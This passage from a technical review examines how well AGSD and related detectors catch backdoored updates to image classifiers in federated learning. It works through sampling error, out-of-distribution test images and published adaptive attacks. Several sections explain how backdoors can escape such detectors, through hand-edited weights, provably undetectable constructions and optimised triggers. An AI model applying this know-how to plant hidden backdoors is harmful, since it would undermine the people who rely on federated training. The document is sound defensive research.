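$$z = \frac{p_b - p_c}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_b(1-p_b) + p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}}$$

Mu and colleagues found that their WaNet networks put 40% of adversarially perturbed images in the target class, whereas an even spread of errors on CIFAR-10 would put 11% there. With 50 images, the gap is 3.5 standard errors, so chance would rarely hide it. With ten images, it is only 1.6 standard errors, and the clean update would put at least as many images in the target class as the backdoored one in about 9% of comparisons.

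The table gives the gap in standard errors for the five sizes that Ali and colleagues tried, with a clean share of 11% throughout.

| Backdoored share | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 14% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Most of the backdoored vision transformers on CIFAR-10 had shares between 14% and 21%. The server would need about 3,000 images to distinguish 14% from 11% as reliably as it can distinguish 40% from 11% with 50 images. More images don't help if the backdoored and clean updates have equal shares, and they make the wrong choice more likely if the backdoored update spreads its answers more evenly than the clean one.

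The calculation also assumes that the class to check is known. AGSD instead takes the largest average over all classes, which is usually too high because the averages are noisy. For an unbiased ten-class model, the true share of every class is 10%, but the most common class gets 27% on average in a sample of ten images and about 17% in a sample of 50. A true share of 40% is hardly inflated, so with ten images the measured gap between the biased and unbiased models shrinks by about half.

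### Shared images and averaged scores

AGSD avoids some of this noise because every update classifies the same perturbed images. An image that both the clean and the backdoored update assign to the target class adds one to each count, so it doesn't affect the difference. In the best case, the backdoored update assigns to the target class every image that the clean update does, plus another 29% of the set. The difference is then 4.5 standard errors with 50 images and 2.0 with ten.

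Averaging the trust index over a cluster also helps, except against errors that the updates share. If the backdoor barely affects the ten images, all the backdoored updates will look clean. AGSD also appears to use the same set in every round, so an unlucky choice could cause the same error repeatedly. If the server drew fresh images from a larger pool each round, the trust history could average out some of these errors.

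### Fifty images for 43 classes

If the server draws 50 images at random from GTSRB's 43 classes, and the classes are equally common, about 13 classes will have no image. With ten images, at least 33 classes will have none. Models often misclassify perturbed signs as similar signs, so a set that happens to contain many speed-limit signs could make clean updates look biased.

A small held-out set also narrows the range of the spread. With ten images, an update can predict at most ten classes, which limits its spread on GTSRB to 0.07, compared with 0.15 for perfectly even predictions on a large set. AGSD can still rank updates correctly, since only the order matters, but small accidental differences have more effect on the ranking.

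Held-out images from the target class are nearly useless, because an untargeted perturbation pushes them out of that class. A balanced ten-class set of 50 contains only five such images, but if half the set came from the target class, those images would hide much of the bias. Images from another dataset avoid this problem unless the two datasets share classes.

### CIFAR-10 photographs on traffic-sign models

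A good reason to use OOD data is that the server may have no access to anything like the clients' data, for example when the clients are hospitals. Ali and colleagues used it because labelling images takes expertise and money, which is a weaker reason because labelling 50 images is cheap.

Ali and colleagues repeated their 500-image experiment on GTSRB classifiers with random CIFAR-10 photographs instead of traffic signs, to see whether unrelated images would work. The trends were the same, even though the photographs show animals and vehicles and are smaller (32 by 32 pixels instead of 45 by 45). They describe the clean classifier as easy to distinguish.

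The full defence worked as well with OOD data when clients had similar class mixes. Across the eight combinations of attack and dataset on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the attack success rate averaged 4.4% with images from the clients' dataset and 2.6% with OOD images. Clean accuracy never differed by more than two points. The small advantage for OOD data is probably due to chance, since each figure comes from one run.

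When client data was skewed, the version using out-of-distribution images was usually weaker, and in two settings it failed to block a backdoor that the standard version blocked.

### What label a frog gets

AGSD's loss rewards predictions that differ from an image's true label. A CIFAR-10 image of a frog has no true label among 43 traffic-sign classes. Ali and colleagues do not say what they used instead, and the choice could change what the defence measures.

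One option is to label the image with the class that the preliminary aggregate predicts. Suppose the aggregate classifies the frog image as a stop sign with probability 0.9. FGSM then pushes the image away from "stop" and toward the other 42 classes in proportion to their probabilities, as it would an ordinary held-out image.

Another option is to keep the label number from CIFAR-10. Frogs are class 6 there, so the code would treat the photograph as traffic-sign class 6 and run without an error. If the aggregate gives class 6 almost no probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is roughly

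$$\nabla_x J \approx 0.9\left(\nabla_x z_{\text{stop}} - \nabla_x z_6\right) + \dots$$

where the remaining terms belong to less likely classes. The perturbation now pushes the frog further into "stop", the class that the model already preferred. AGSD would then measure how strongly each update favours a default class for unfamiliar images. A backdoor might well influence that default, but so might an honest client's data.

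A loss without labels avoids the problem. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, use PGD to raise a model's highest class probability on an OOD image, whichever class that is. Their score is the average rise over $n$ images, where $x'_i$ is the perturbed version of $x_i$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_j f_j(x'_i) - \max_j f_j(x_i)\right]$$

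The method classifies a model as backdoored if $S$ is unusually large compared with the scores of a clean model. It was 79.4% accurate without any training data and 90.7% accurate with a small set of clean images.

The score uses per-image confidence, so it doesn't depend on whether the predictions fall into one class. Unlike AGSD's pooled confidence, it therefore provides evidence that perturbation can make backdoored models overconfident in the ordinary sense. But Mirzaei and colleagues tested finished classifiers one at a time, and an accuracy of 79.4% leaves many errors.

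### The local-minimum conjecture

Ali and colleagues conjecture that adversarial bias and overconfidence do not depend on the distribution of the training data. They attribute both to local minima that the backdoor's features create. On this view, gradient steps from almost any starting point lead into a region around the target class, so images of frogs or random noise would work as well as images of traffic signs for detecting the backdoor.

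The results of Mirzaei and colleagues count against the strict version of this claim. They found a larger gap between clean and backdoored models when the out-of-distribution images looked similar to the training data. For a CIFAR-10 model, a photograph of a fish worked better than a handwritten digit. They explain that similar images lie closer to the model's decision boundary, so a perturbation can push them across it more easily. Even if a backdoor makes the model's prediction easier to change for every image, a small perturbation doesn't work equally well on all of them.

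A direct test would take several sets of images, from real traffic signs to unrelated photographs to noise, and perturb each set against the same clean and backdoored updates. If the conjecture is right, the gap between the clean and backdoored updates should be about the same for every set. The test should also record which class the perturbed images are assigned to, because the plots that Ali and colleagues published show only how concentrated the predictions are and can't confirm that CIFAR-10 photographs end up in the attacker's class.

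The same test should include unperturbed photographs, because a model that doesn't recognise an image may predict a common training label, such as the enlarged target class. If the model already assigns many of the unperturbed photographs to that class, the perturbation and its local minima may explain little of the result.

### Searching for a backdoor from noise

The data-free TrojanNet detector (DF-TND) can find a backdoor even from random noise if it searches for long enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed it alongside DL-TND, which needs a few images per class. DF-TND starts from an arbitrary image $x$ and, like Neural Cleanse, replaces part of it using a mask $m$ and a pattern $\delta$, producing an altered image $\hat x$.

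It looks for the replacement that most strongly activates the neurons in the layer before the final classification. If $r_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and there are $d$ neurons, the search solves

$$\max_{m,\,\delta,\,w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, r_i(\hat x) - \lambda\|m\|_1, \qquad w_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The penalty on $m$ keeps the changed area small. The weights $w_i$ let the search concentrate on the neurons that matter, so nobody has to choose those neurons by hand. For any image, the sum is largest when all the weight goes to the most active neuron, so the search effectively maximizes the activation of a single neuron.

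DF-TND then measures how much the raw score $f_k$ of each class has risen, averaged over $N$ starting images:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f_k(\hat x_i) - f_k(x_i)\right]$$

The method reports a backdoor with target class $k$ if $L_k$ exceeds a threshold. The search doesn't target any particular class, so a large rise for one class suggests that the most excitable neurons are part of a shortcut.

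Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested ten backdoored and ten clean networks. Starting from random noise, the AUC was 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The highest AUC with real images was 1.00. Ten networks of each kind give only 100 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, so an AUC of 0.99 means roughly one pair was ranked in the wrong order. On backdoored networks the search often reproduced the shape of the trigger, sometimes in a different colour or place, while on clean networks it produced patterns that looked like noise.

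The AUC remained at 0.94 for backdoors with an 82% success rate but fell to 0.70 for those with a 30% success rate. DL-TND, which uses real images, reached 0.82 on the same weak backdoors. Real data may therefore matter most for weak backdoors, which are also where sampling error hurts AGSD most.

These results support the idea that the shortcut can be reached from any image, but they don't show that AGSD's single FGSM step can reach it. DF-TND takes 5,000 steps and can replace pixels completely. Even with one starting image per update, ten updates would need 50,000 gradient computations per round, ten times as many as the ten CIFAR-10 clients need for one pass through their data.

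### Planting a task that only attackers preserve

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) uses out-of-distribution images without perturbing them. The method builds on the finding that a model gradually forgot a backdoor once training on it stopped, but kept it much longer when then trained on a second backdoor with the same target class. Li and Dai suggest that both backdoors teach the model to put unusual images in the target class, so training on one helps preserve the other.

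At the start of each round, the server gives every out-of-distribution image a random label from the clients' classes and briefly trains the global model on these pairs. A penalty keeps the weights close to their previous values. The server then sends this model to the clients. Honest training should erase the random labels, while training on a backdoor should preserve those that match the target class.

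When the updates return, the server first restores the averages that the network's normalisation layers recorded on the OOD images. Without this correction, the arbitrary labels would seem forgotten even in a backdoored update. The server then computes the accuracy separately for the OOD images assigned to each class, and rejects an update if the highest of these accuracies exceeds a threshold (95% for CIFAR-10).

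Li and Dai tested the defence on CIFAR-10 split very unevenly across 100 clients, with ten clients per round. Against a patch backdoor planted late in training, it caught 99% of the malicious updates and rejected 15% of the honest ones. Flame caught under 2% of the malicious updates and rejected 44% of the honest ones. Detection was often worse early in training, and for one attack it was only 17%. When an attacker first trained on clean data to erase the server's labels, detection fell to 53%. Capping the length of updates raised it to 75%.

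They also varied the number and source of the OOD images. The table shows averages over five runs on CIFAR-10.

| Source of images | Number | Backdoored updates detected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 97% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 89% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 800 | 96% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,100 | 96% | 19% |
| Random photographs | 800 | 96% | 19% |
| Handwritten characters | 800 | 93% | 32% |
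| Random noise | 800 | 90% | 41% |

Few or very dissimilar images mostly harm honest clients. Sampling error can explain the jump at 100 images. With ten images per class, an update exceeds the 95% threshold only if it gets all ten right for some class. Suppose an honest update still remembers 80% of the arbitrary labels. The chance of a perfect score in at least one of the ten classes is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.8^{10}\right)^{10} \approx 0.68$$

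The chance falls to about 11% with 20 images per class and to about 0.03% with 80. The real rejection rate stopped falling much earlier, at around 20%, so most of the remaining false alarms must come from something other than the size of the set.

### Favourite classes for unfamiliar images

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attributes these false alarms to "OOD prediction bias", the tendency of clean networks to assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence. If an honest update classifies 97% of all OOD images as ships, it will match the server's label on about 97% of those that the server happened to label "ship". The server will reject the update, even though it may retain none of the arbitrary labels.

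Among five clients from one round, Li and Dai found honest ones whose models favoured one class even when the server had planted no labels. Planting labels made the problem worse. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99% of updates in rounds without attackers, which suggests that false alarms can be much more common than Li and Dai found.

In Coward, the server plants its own backdoor on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A client that trains a different backdoor tends to overwrite the server's, so Coward reverses the test and treats high accuracy on the planted backdoor as a sign of honesty. Confident predictions on OOD images therefore do less harm to detection.

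AGSD can't reverse its test in this way, and it penalises updates with a favourite class. As with natural backdoors, this harms an honest client mainly when the favourite class comes from its own data rather than from the global model. This could explain why AGSD's out-of-distribution version did worse when clients' data were skewed, though those single runs were too erratic to confirm it.

The bias also casts some doubt on the method of Mirzaei and colleagues, who assume that before perturbation, the highest probability a model with $k$ classes gives an OOD image is about $1/k$. If the model is already 90% confident, perturbation can raise that probability by at most 10 percentage points.

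### Biased and synthetic held-out sets

Some defences depend more on the server's data than AGSD does. In FLTrust, the server trains its own copy of the model on a small clean dataset, the root data. The closer a client's update is in direction to the server's update, the more weight the server gives it. If the root data contain too many images of one class, the server's update will be biased towards that class, and so will the client updates that get the most weight. A biased held-out set can also make AGSD choose the wrong cluster, but the server never trains on the images, so they don't bias the model directly.

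A server without suitable images could generate them. *SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 14,523 pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes in exaggerated artistic styles. The server runs each client's model on these pictures, without perturbing them, and computes the average entropy of the predictions. Entropy is high when a model divides its probability among many classes. The server rejects clients whose average entropy is unusually low or high and keeps the rest.

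Alharbi and colleagues report that, with 40% of clients malicious and moderately uneven data, this rule caught every attacker and rejected 17% of honest clients. The 17% figure doesn't fit the rule they describe, which keeps only the middle 40% of scores and so rejects 60% of all clients. Since only 40% are malicious, at least a third of the honest clients must be rejected.

Their backdoored updates had higher entropy than clean ones, so they were less confident. Ali and colleagues found the opposite on perturbed images. Both results can hold, because a backdoor could make a model less certain about ordinary pictures and still make it easy for perturbations to push them into the target class. This means the direction of the confidence signal can depend on the images and on how strongly the server perturbs them. If AGSD's single step had little effect on some set of images, its confidence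 term could favour the attackers.

Alharbi and colleagues also found that real CIFAR-10 images did slightly better than synthetic ones. An unbalanced synthetic set lowered accuracy and weakened protection against the backdoor, especially when clients' data were uneven. Their set is about 290 times the size of AGSD's default, so these results are weak evidence of how well 50 synthetic images would work. Generated images would come with the labels that AGSD's loss needs, because the prompt for each image names a class. The server could also generate the same number of images for every class, including all 43 traffic signs.

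## Backdoors that show little of the signal

The pull towards the target class seems to come from training on mislabelled images, which is how most attackers plant a backdoor. Backdoors written directly into a network's weights work almost perfectly and show no such pull. But nobody appears to have tested whether they survive federated averaging, so it isn't clear that they threaten AGSD in practice.

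Ali and colleagues tested AGSD against attacks meant to weaken the signals it relies on, and it blocked nearly all of them. But the two attacks aimed most directly at adversarial bias hardly worked even without a defence, so these tests provide little evidence about the most important case, a working backdoor that shows little adversarial bias.

### AGSD's adaptive tests

Ali and colleagues ran five adaptive attacks that they chose or designed with AGSD in mind, all on GTSRB. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent. For the attacks with several targets and with soft labels, it gives the range over five shares of poisoned data, from 25% to 65%.

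| Attack | What it should weaken | No defence | AGSD | AGSD (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several target classes | Bias towards one class | 34–91 / 9–28 | 85–87 / 2–14 | 83–87 / 5–15 |
| Adversarially trained backdoor | Response to FGSM | 21 / 20 | 86 / 0 | 67 / 0 |
| Soft labels | Confidence | 89–91 / 100 | 78–91 / 0–5 | 85–91 / 0–7 |
| Split trigger, 25% poisoned | Clustering | 95 / 100 | 86 / 0 | 90 / 5 |
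| Split trigger, 45% poisoned | Clustering | 16 / 0 | 86 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Updates kept close to clean ones | Clustering | 88 / 100 | 90 / 1 | 90 / 0 |

A low attack success rate under AGSD is little evidence that the defense works if the attack also fails against plain averaging. That leaves three informative tests: soft labels, the split trigger with 25% poisoned data, and updates kept close to clean ones. None of these attacks was meant to reduce adversarial bias.

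### Several targets and adversarial training

A backdoor with several triggers, each with its own target class, should spread perturbed images over several classes. Suppose a GTSRB model assigns 80% of them to its target classes, with nearly full confidence in each prediction. Its pooled confidence is about 0.80 if there is one target, but about 0.16 if the images are split equally among five, and the spread rises from 0.077 to 0.107. In the earlier calculation for skewed data, an honest client with 30% of its images in one class had a pooled confidence of 0.30, so it would look more suspicious than the attacker with five targets.

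The published test can't confirm or refute this. The attack reached an average ASR of only 21% without a defence, and AGSD reduced it to 8% or 9%, a much smaller reduction than for the attacks that worked. A stronger attack might also bring the bias back, because one of its targets could be easier to reach than the others.

The attack in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) would be a better test. The paper reports that Flame easily filters out updates from competing attacks, and that its own attack remains a significant threat when the defender also screens inputs after training. It leaves the detection of adversarial examples to future work.

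The other attack on the bias trains the backdoored model to resist FGSM. Without a defence, the global model's accuracy was 21%, so the attack mostly ruined the model instead of planting a backdoor. Multi-Krum and Flame, which use no perturbed images, both held the attack's success rate to 12% and kept accuracy at 85% or higher.

The weakness may arise because an attacker who trains against FGSM erases its own backdoor. The repair method of Mu and colleagues removes backdoors in the same way, by training on adversarial images with their correct labels. If this explanation is right, an attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning can't easily remove the signal without losing the backdoor. This is probably the best argument for AGSD, but one failed attack is weak evidence for it.

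### Low confidence and similar updates

Soft labels teach the model to give the target class a moderate probability on triggered images instead of near certainty. The attack comes from an earlier paper by the same four researchers. The attack's ASR was 100% against plain averaging at every poisoning rate and at most 7% against AGSD. This result would be expected if AGSD's confidence score mainly measures bias.

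However, with 45% poisoned data, standard AGSD was less accurate than plain averaging (78% compared with 89%). In a plot of one run, AGSD occasionally let low-confidence updates through, and accuracy dropped when it did.

The remaining attacks try to make backdoored updates resemble clean ones. One splits the trigger among several clients, and the other keeps each malicious update close to a clean update that the same client trained. At 25% poisoning, both had an ASR of 100% against plain averaging, Multi-Krum and Flame, but at most 5% against AGSD. With 45% poisoned data, the split trigger ruined the undefended model without planting a backdoor, so AGSD's result in that test shows only that it kept out harmful updates.

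Under AGSD's rules, an attacker can succeed in a given round if its updates either land in the same cluster as clean ones or have trust indices at least similar to theirs, though Ali and colleagues argue that it must meet both conditions. Within the cluster it selects, the server checks only trust histories, not individual trust indices. If backdoored updates were spread at random over both clusters, each would be in the selected one about half the time. In the earlier worked round, being there more than 38% of the time was enough for an attacker's history to rise despite a strong signal. The low ASRs therefore suggest that the clustering still separated the updates and accounts for much of AGSD's resistance to these two attacks.

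None of the five attacks trains directly against the trust index. The MARS defence scores neurons by their weights, and an attack aimed directly at that score exposed its weakness.

### Backdoors written into the weights

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, provides the strongest counterexample. The attacker edits the weights of an already trained clean model by hand, without training on triggered images. Across four datasets, the backdoors had success rates of at least 96% and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

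In the PGD tests on CIFAR-10, the poisoned models' errors were biased towards the target class, but the edited models' errors were not. Every model had the same target, class 0, so averaging over ten models couldn't have hidden a shared bias.

Convolutional networks with edited weights were also more robust to adversarial perturbations, classifying 61% to 62% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 15% for poisoned networks. On a balanced held-out set, correct predictions are spread evenly over the classes, so AGSD could rate an edited model as unusually clean.

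Hong and colleagues also cut out the part of each perturbed image where the trigger would be and pasted it onto other images. In poisoned networks without convolutional layers, these patches activated the backdoor in 44% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset and trigger. In edited networks of the same type, they did so in at most 19% of cases. In convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the patches hardly worked whether the backdoor came from poisoning or editing (14% to 18%). Lee and colleagues found a similar difference between small and larger networks.

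Their explanation resembles Ali and colleagues' local-minimum conjecture but applies only to poisoning. Training on triggered images supposedly creates a large minimum that gradient steps reach easily, while editing creates a narrow one that they miss. As support, they report that the loss on triggered images usually curves less in edited models. These measurements vary a lot and concern changes to the weights, whereas a perturbation changes the image.

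A simpler explanation is that the edited neurons barely activate on clean images, like the dormant neurons that Wu and Wang describe, and so contribute little to the gradient.

Premise 1 therefore has to be narrower. By definition, every backdoor has a trigger that makes the model predict the target class. Poisoning often also makes it easier for other small changes to the input to produce that prediction, and AGSD depends on this side effect. An attacker can avoid the side effect by planting the backdoor differently.

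### Whether such backdoors survive averaging

Hong and colleagues studied a supplier who delivers a finished model. A federated client returns only one of perhaps ten updates, and averaging could damage an edited backdoor badly. Suppose its signal passes through $L$ edited layers whose weights carried none of it before. If one client in ten makes the edits, averaging shrinks each change to a tenth, and the signal that reaches the output is roughly

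$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^L$$

of its original strength, or a thousandth for three layers. If 45% of the sampled clients made identical edits, about 9% would remain. Real networks have thresholds and normalisation layers, so the true loss could be smaller or larger.

Averaging dilutes poisoned backdoors too, but malicious clients train again from the averaged model in later rounds, and training adjusts all the layers together. An attacker could also edit the model again each round. Honest training may not undo the edits, since the handcrafted backdoors still had success rates of at least 88% after five passes over clean data.

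The closest federated experiment is in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023), which tests an attack with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The malicious clients edit about 1% of the weights directly and also train on triggered images. Fang and Chen consider this training necessary because the edits make the network react to the trigger without linking it to the target class. The edits alone would also make the update look quite different from honest ones. Since the attack includes ordinary backdoor training, it may well produce the usual bias, but Fang and Chen did not measure this.

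If a purely edited update stands out in the same way, AGSD's clustering should isolate it. The trust index would then have to reject that cluster, which it might not do without a pull towards the target class. A simulation in which malicious clients edit their weights every round could settle both questions by recording the trust index before averaging and the ASR after it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

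Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors escape every practical test. They compare an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier $h$, with a malicious one, which returns $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a slight change to any input that flips its class. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that runs in polynomial time,

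$$\left|P[D(\tilde h) = 1] - P[D(h) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows.

In the weaker, black-box version, the tester can only choose inputs and see the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Their construction uses digital signatures, and even someone who can read all of the backdoored model's weights can't efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original.

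This applies to the trust index because the spread $\sigma_i$ and the pooled confidence $\eta_i$ depend only on an update's outputs on the perturbed images. FGSM and PGD are efficient procedures, so they won't find an image on which the two models differ. The backdoored update would get the same trust index as its clean original, even if the server used that update to compute the perturbations for a million images. The theorem concerns predicted labels in two-class models, so this conclusion assumes that the construction can also leave the probabilities of a many-class model unchanged.

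But AGSD also clusters updates by their weights, and this backdoor is not designed to be hidden from someone who inspects them. The backdoor also adds a component to the network, while a federated client must return weights for the architecture that the server chose. The component would also have to survive averaging. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it, but their method protects the network against a change to any single weight, and averaging changes many at once.

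In the white-box version, the test has access to the weights and the training data. The result covers networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where only the output layer is trained. The attacker follows the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One construction assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Another, for networks with the common ReLU activation, assumes that finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard.

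A federated client can't easily use this method. The server supplies the starting weights, so a client that replaced a whole layer with new random numbers would return an update unlike any other. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further gradient descent.

The theorems therefore rule out any guarantee that a perturbation score will detect every backdoor, but they don't show that a client can insert an undetectable backdoor into an averaged model.

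### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, identify a limit unrelated to computing power. They argue that without assumptions about the data, a trigger is just another feature. They added hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to other images then made the model more likely to predict "cat". The poisoned pictures are plausible and correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

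Some such features arise without an attacker. For example, placing a tennis ball in an ImageNet picture can make a normal model classify the picture as "tennis ball". Tao and colleagues compare natural backdoors to vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

Ali and colleagues describe this as a theoretical result, but Khaddaj and colleagues support it with an argument and examples, not an impossibility proof like that of Goldwasser and colleagues. Their conclusion is that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. They propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ training examples contain it. The feature's strength is then

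$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

which is how much one more example helps. A trigger has to be strong in this sense if a few poisoned images are to be enough. An attacker who chooses a weaker trigger leaves some natural feature that would work better as a backdoor.

AGSD makes a comparable assumption, that a backdoor attracts perturbed images more strongly than anything an honest client has learned. It needs this assumption even though it doesn't need an honest majority. The handcrafted backdoors violate the assumption. They also fall outside the definition of strength, because no training example contains their trigger.

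A server that compares updates has information that Khaddaj and colleagues do not give their defender, because features common to everyone's data should show up in all the updates. But updates could also differ for innocent reasons. If one carmaker's vehicles drive in a region where a certain sticker appears only on stop signs, honest training may teach its model to associate the sticker with "stop". Another client could plant the same association deliberately and produce an identical update, so comparing updates within a round can reveal unusual learning but not whether it was intended as an attack.

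### Attacks published since AGSD

Nobody appears to have tested an attack from 2025 or 2026 against AGSD or any other detection score based on adversarial perturbations. Yan and colleagues came closest by testing A3FL, but that attack is older and their defence doesn't score updates.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, the most systematic recent work on adaptive attacks, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against 13 defences and ran seven of them. The attacker knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. Among 20 clients, one malicious client was enough to defeat Krum, and two were enough to defeat Flame with an ASR of 56%. None of the 13 defences scores an update by its response to adversarial perturbations.

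Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious and the average honest update. Outlier detection catches attacks with a large $\delta$, and fine-tuning on clean data removes those with a small one, so a defence that uses only one of these methods stays vulnerable to some attacks. AGSD's clustering should be vulnerable to attacks with a small $\delta$. But $\delta$ doesn't predict whether the trust index will catch an attack, because two updates at the same distance from the honest average can respond very differently to perturbed images. Fenaux and colleagues' defence, which combines both methods, withstood every attack they tried, but in its main setting it used 2,000 clean images from the clients' distribution, 40 times as many as AGSD.

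Attacks that optimise their triggers may also leave little for a perturbation test to find, because the more a trigger exploits weaknesses the model already has, the less the attacker needs to change the weights. Dao and colleagues found that no robust aggregation rule (a replacement for plain averaging that limits the influence of single updates) reliably stopped A3FL or IBA. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for learning without a central server, reports that IBA reached an ASR above 67% against every defence on CIFAR-10, including Flame. AGSD's low ASRs against IBA don't settle whether it can detect such attacks, because the version tested was probably weaker. A test with the version from either benchmark would have to record the trust indices as well as the ASR, since IBA's trigger works partly without a backdoor.
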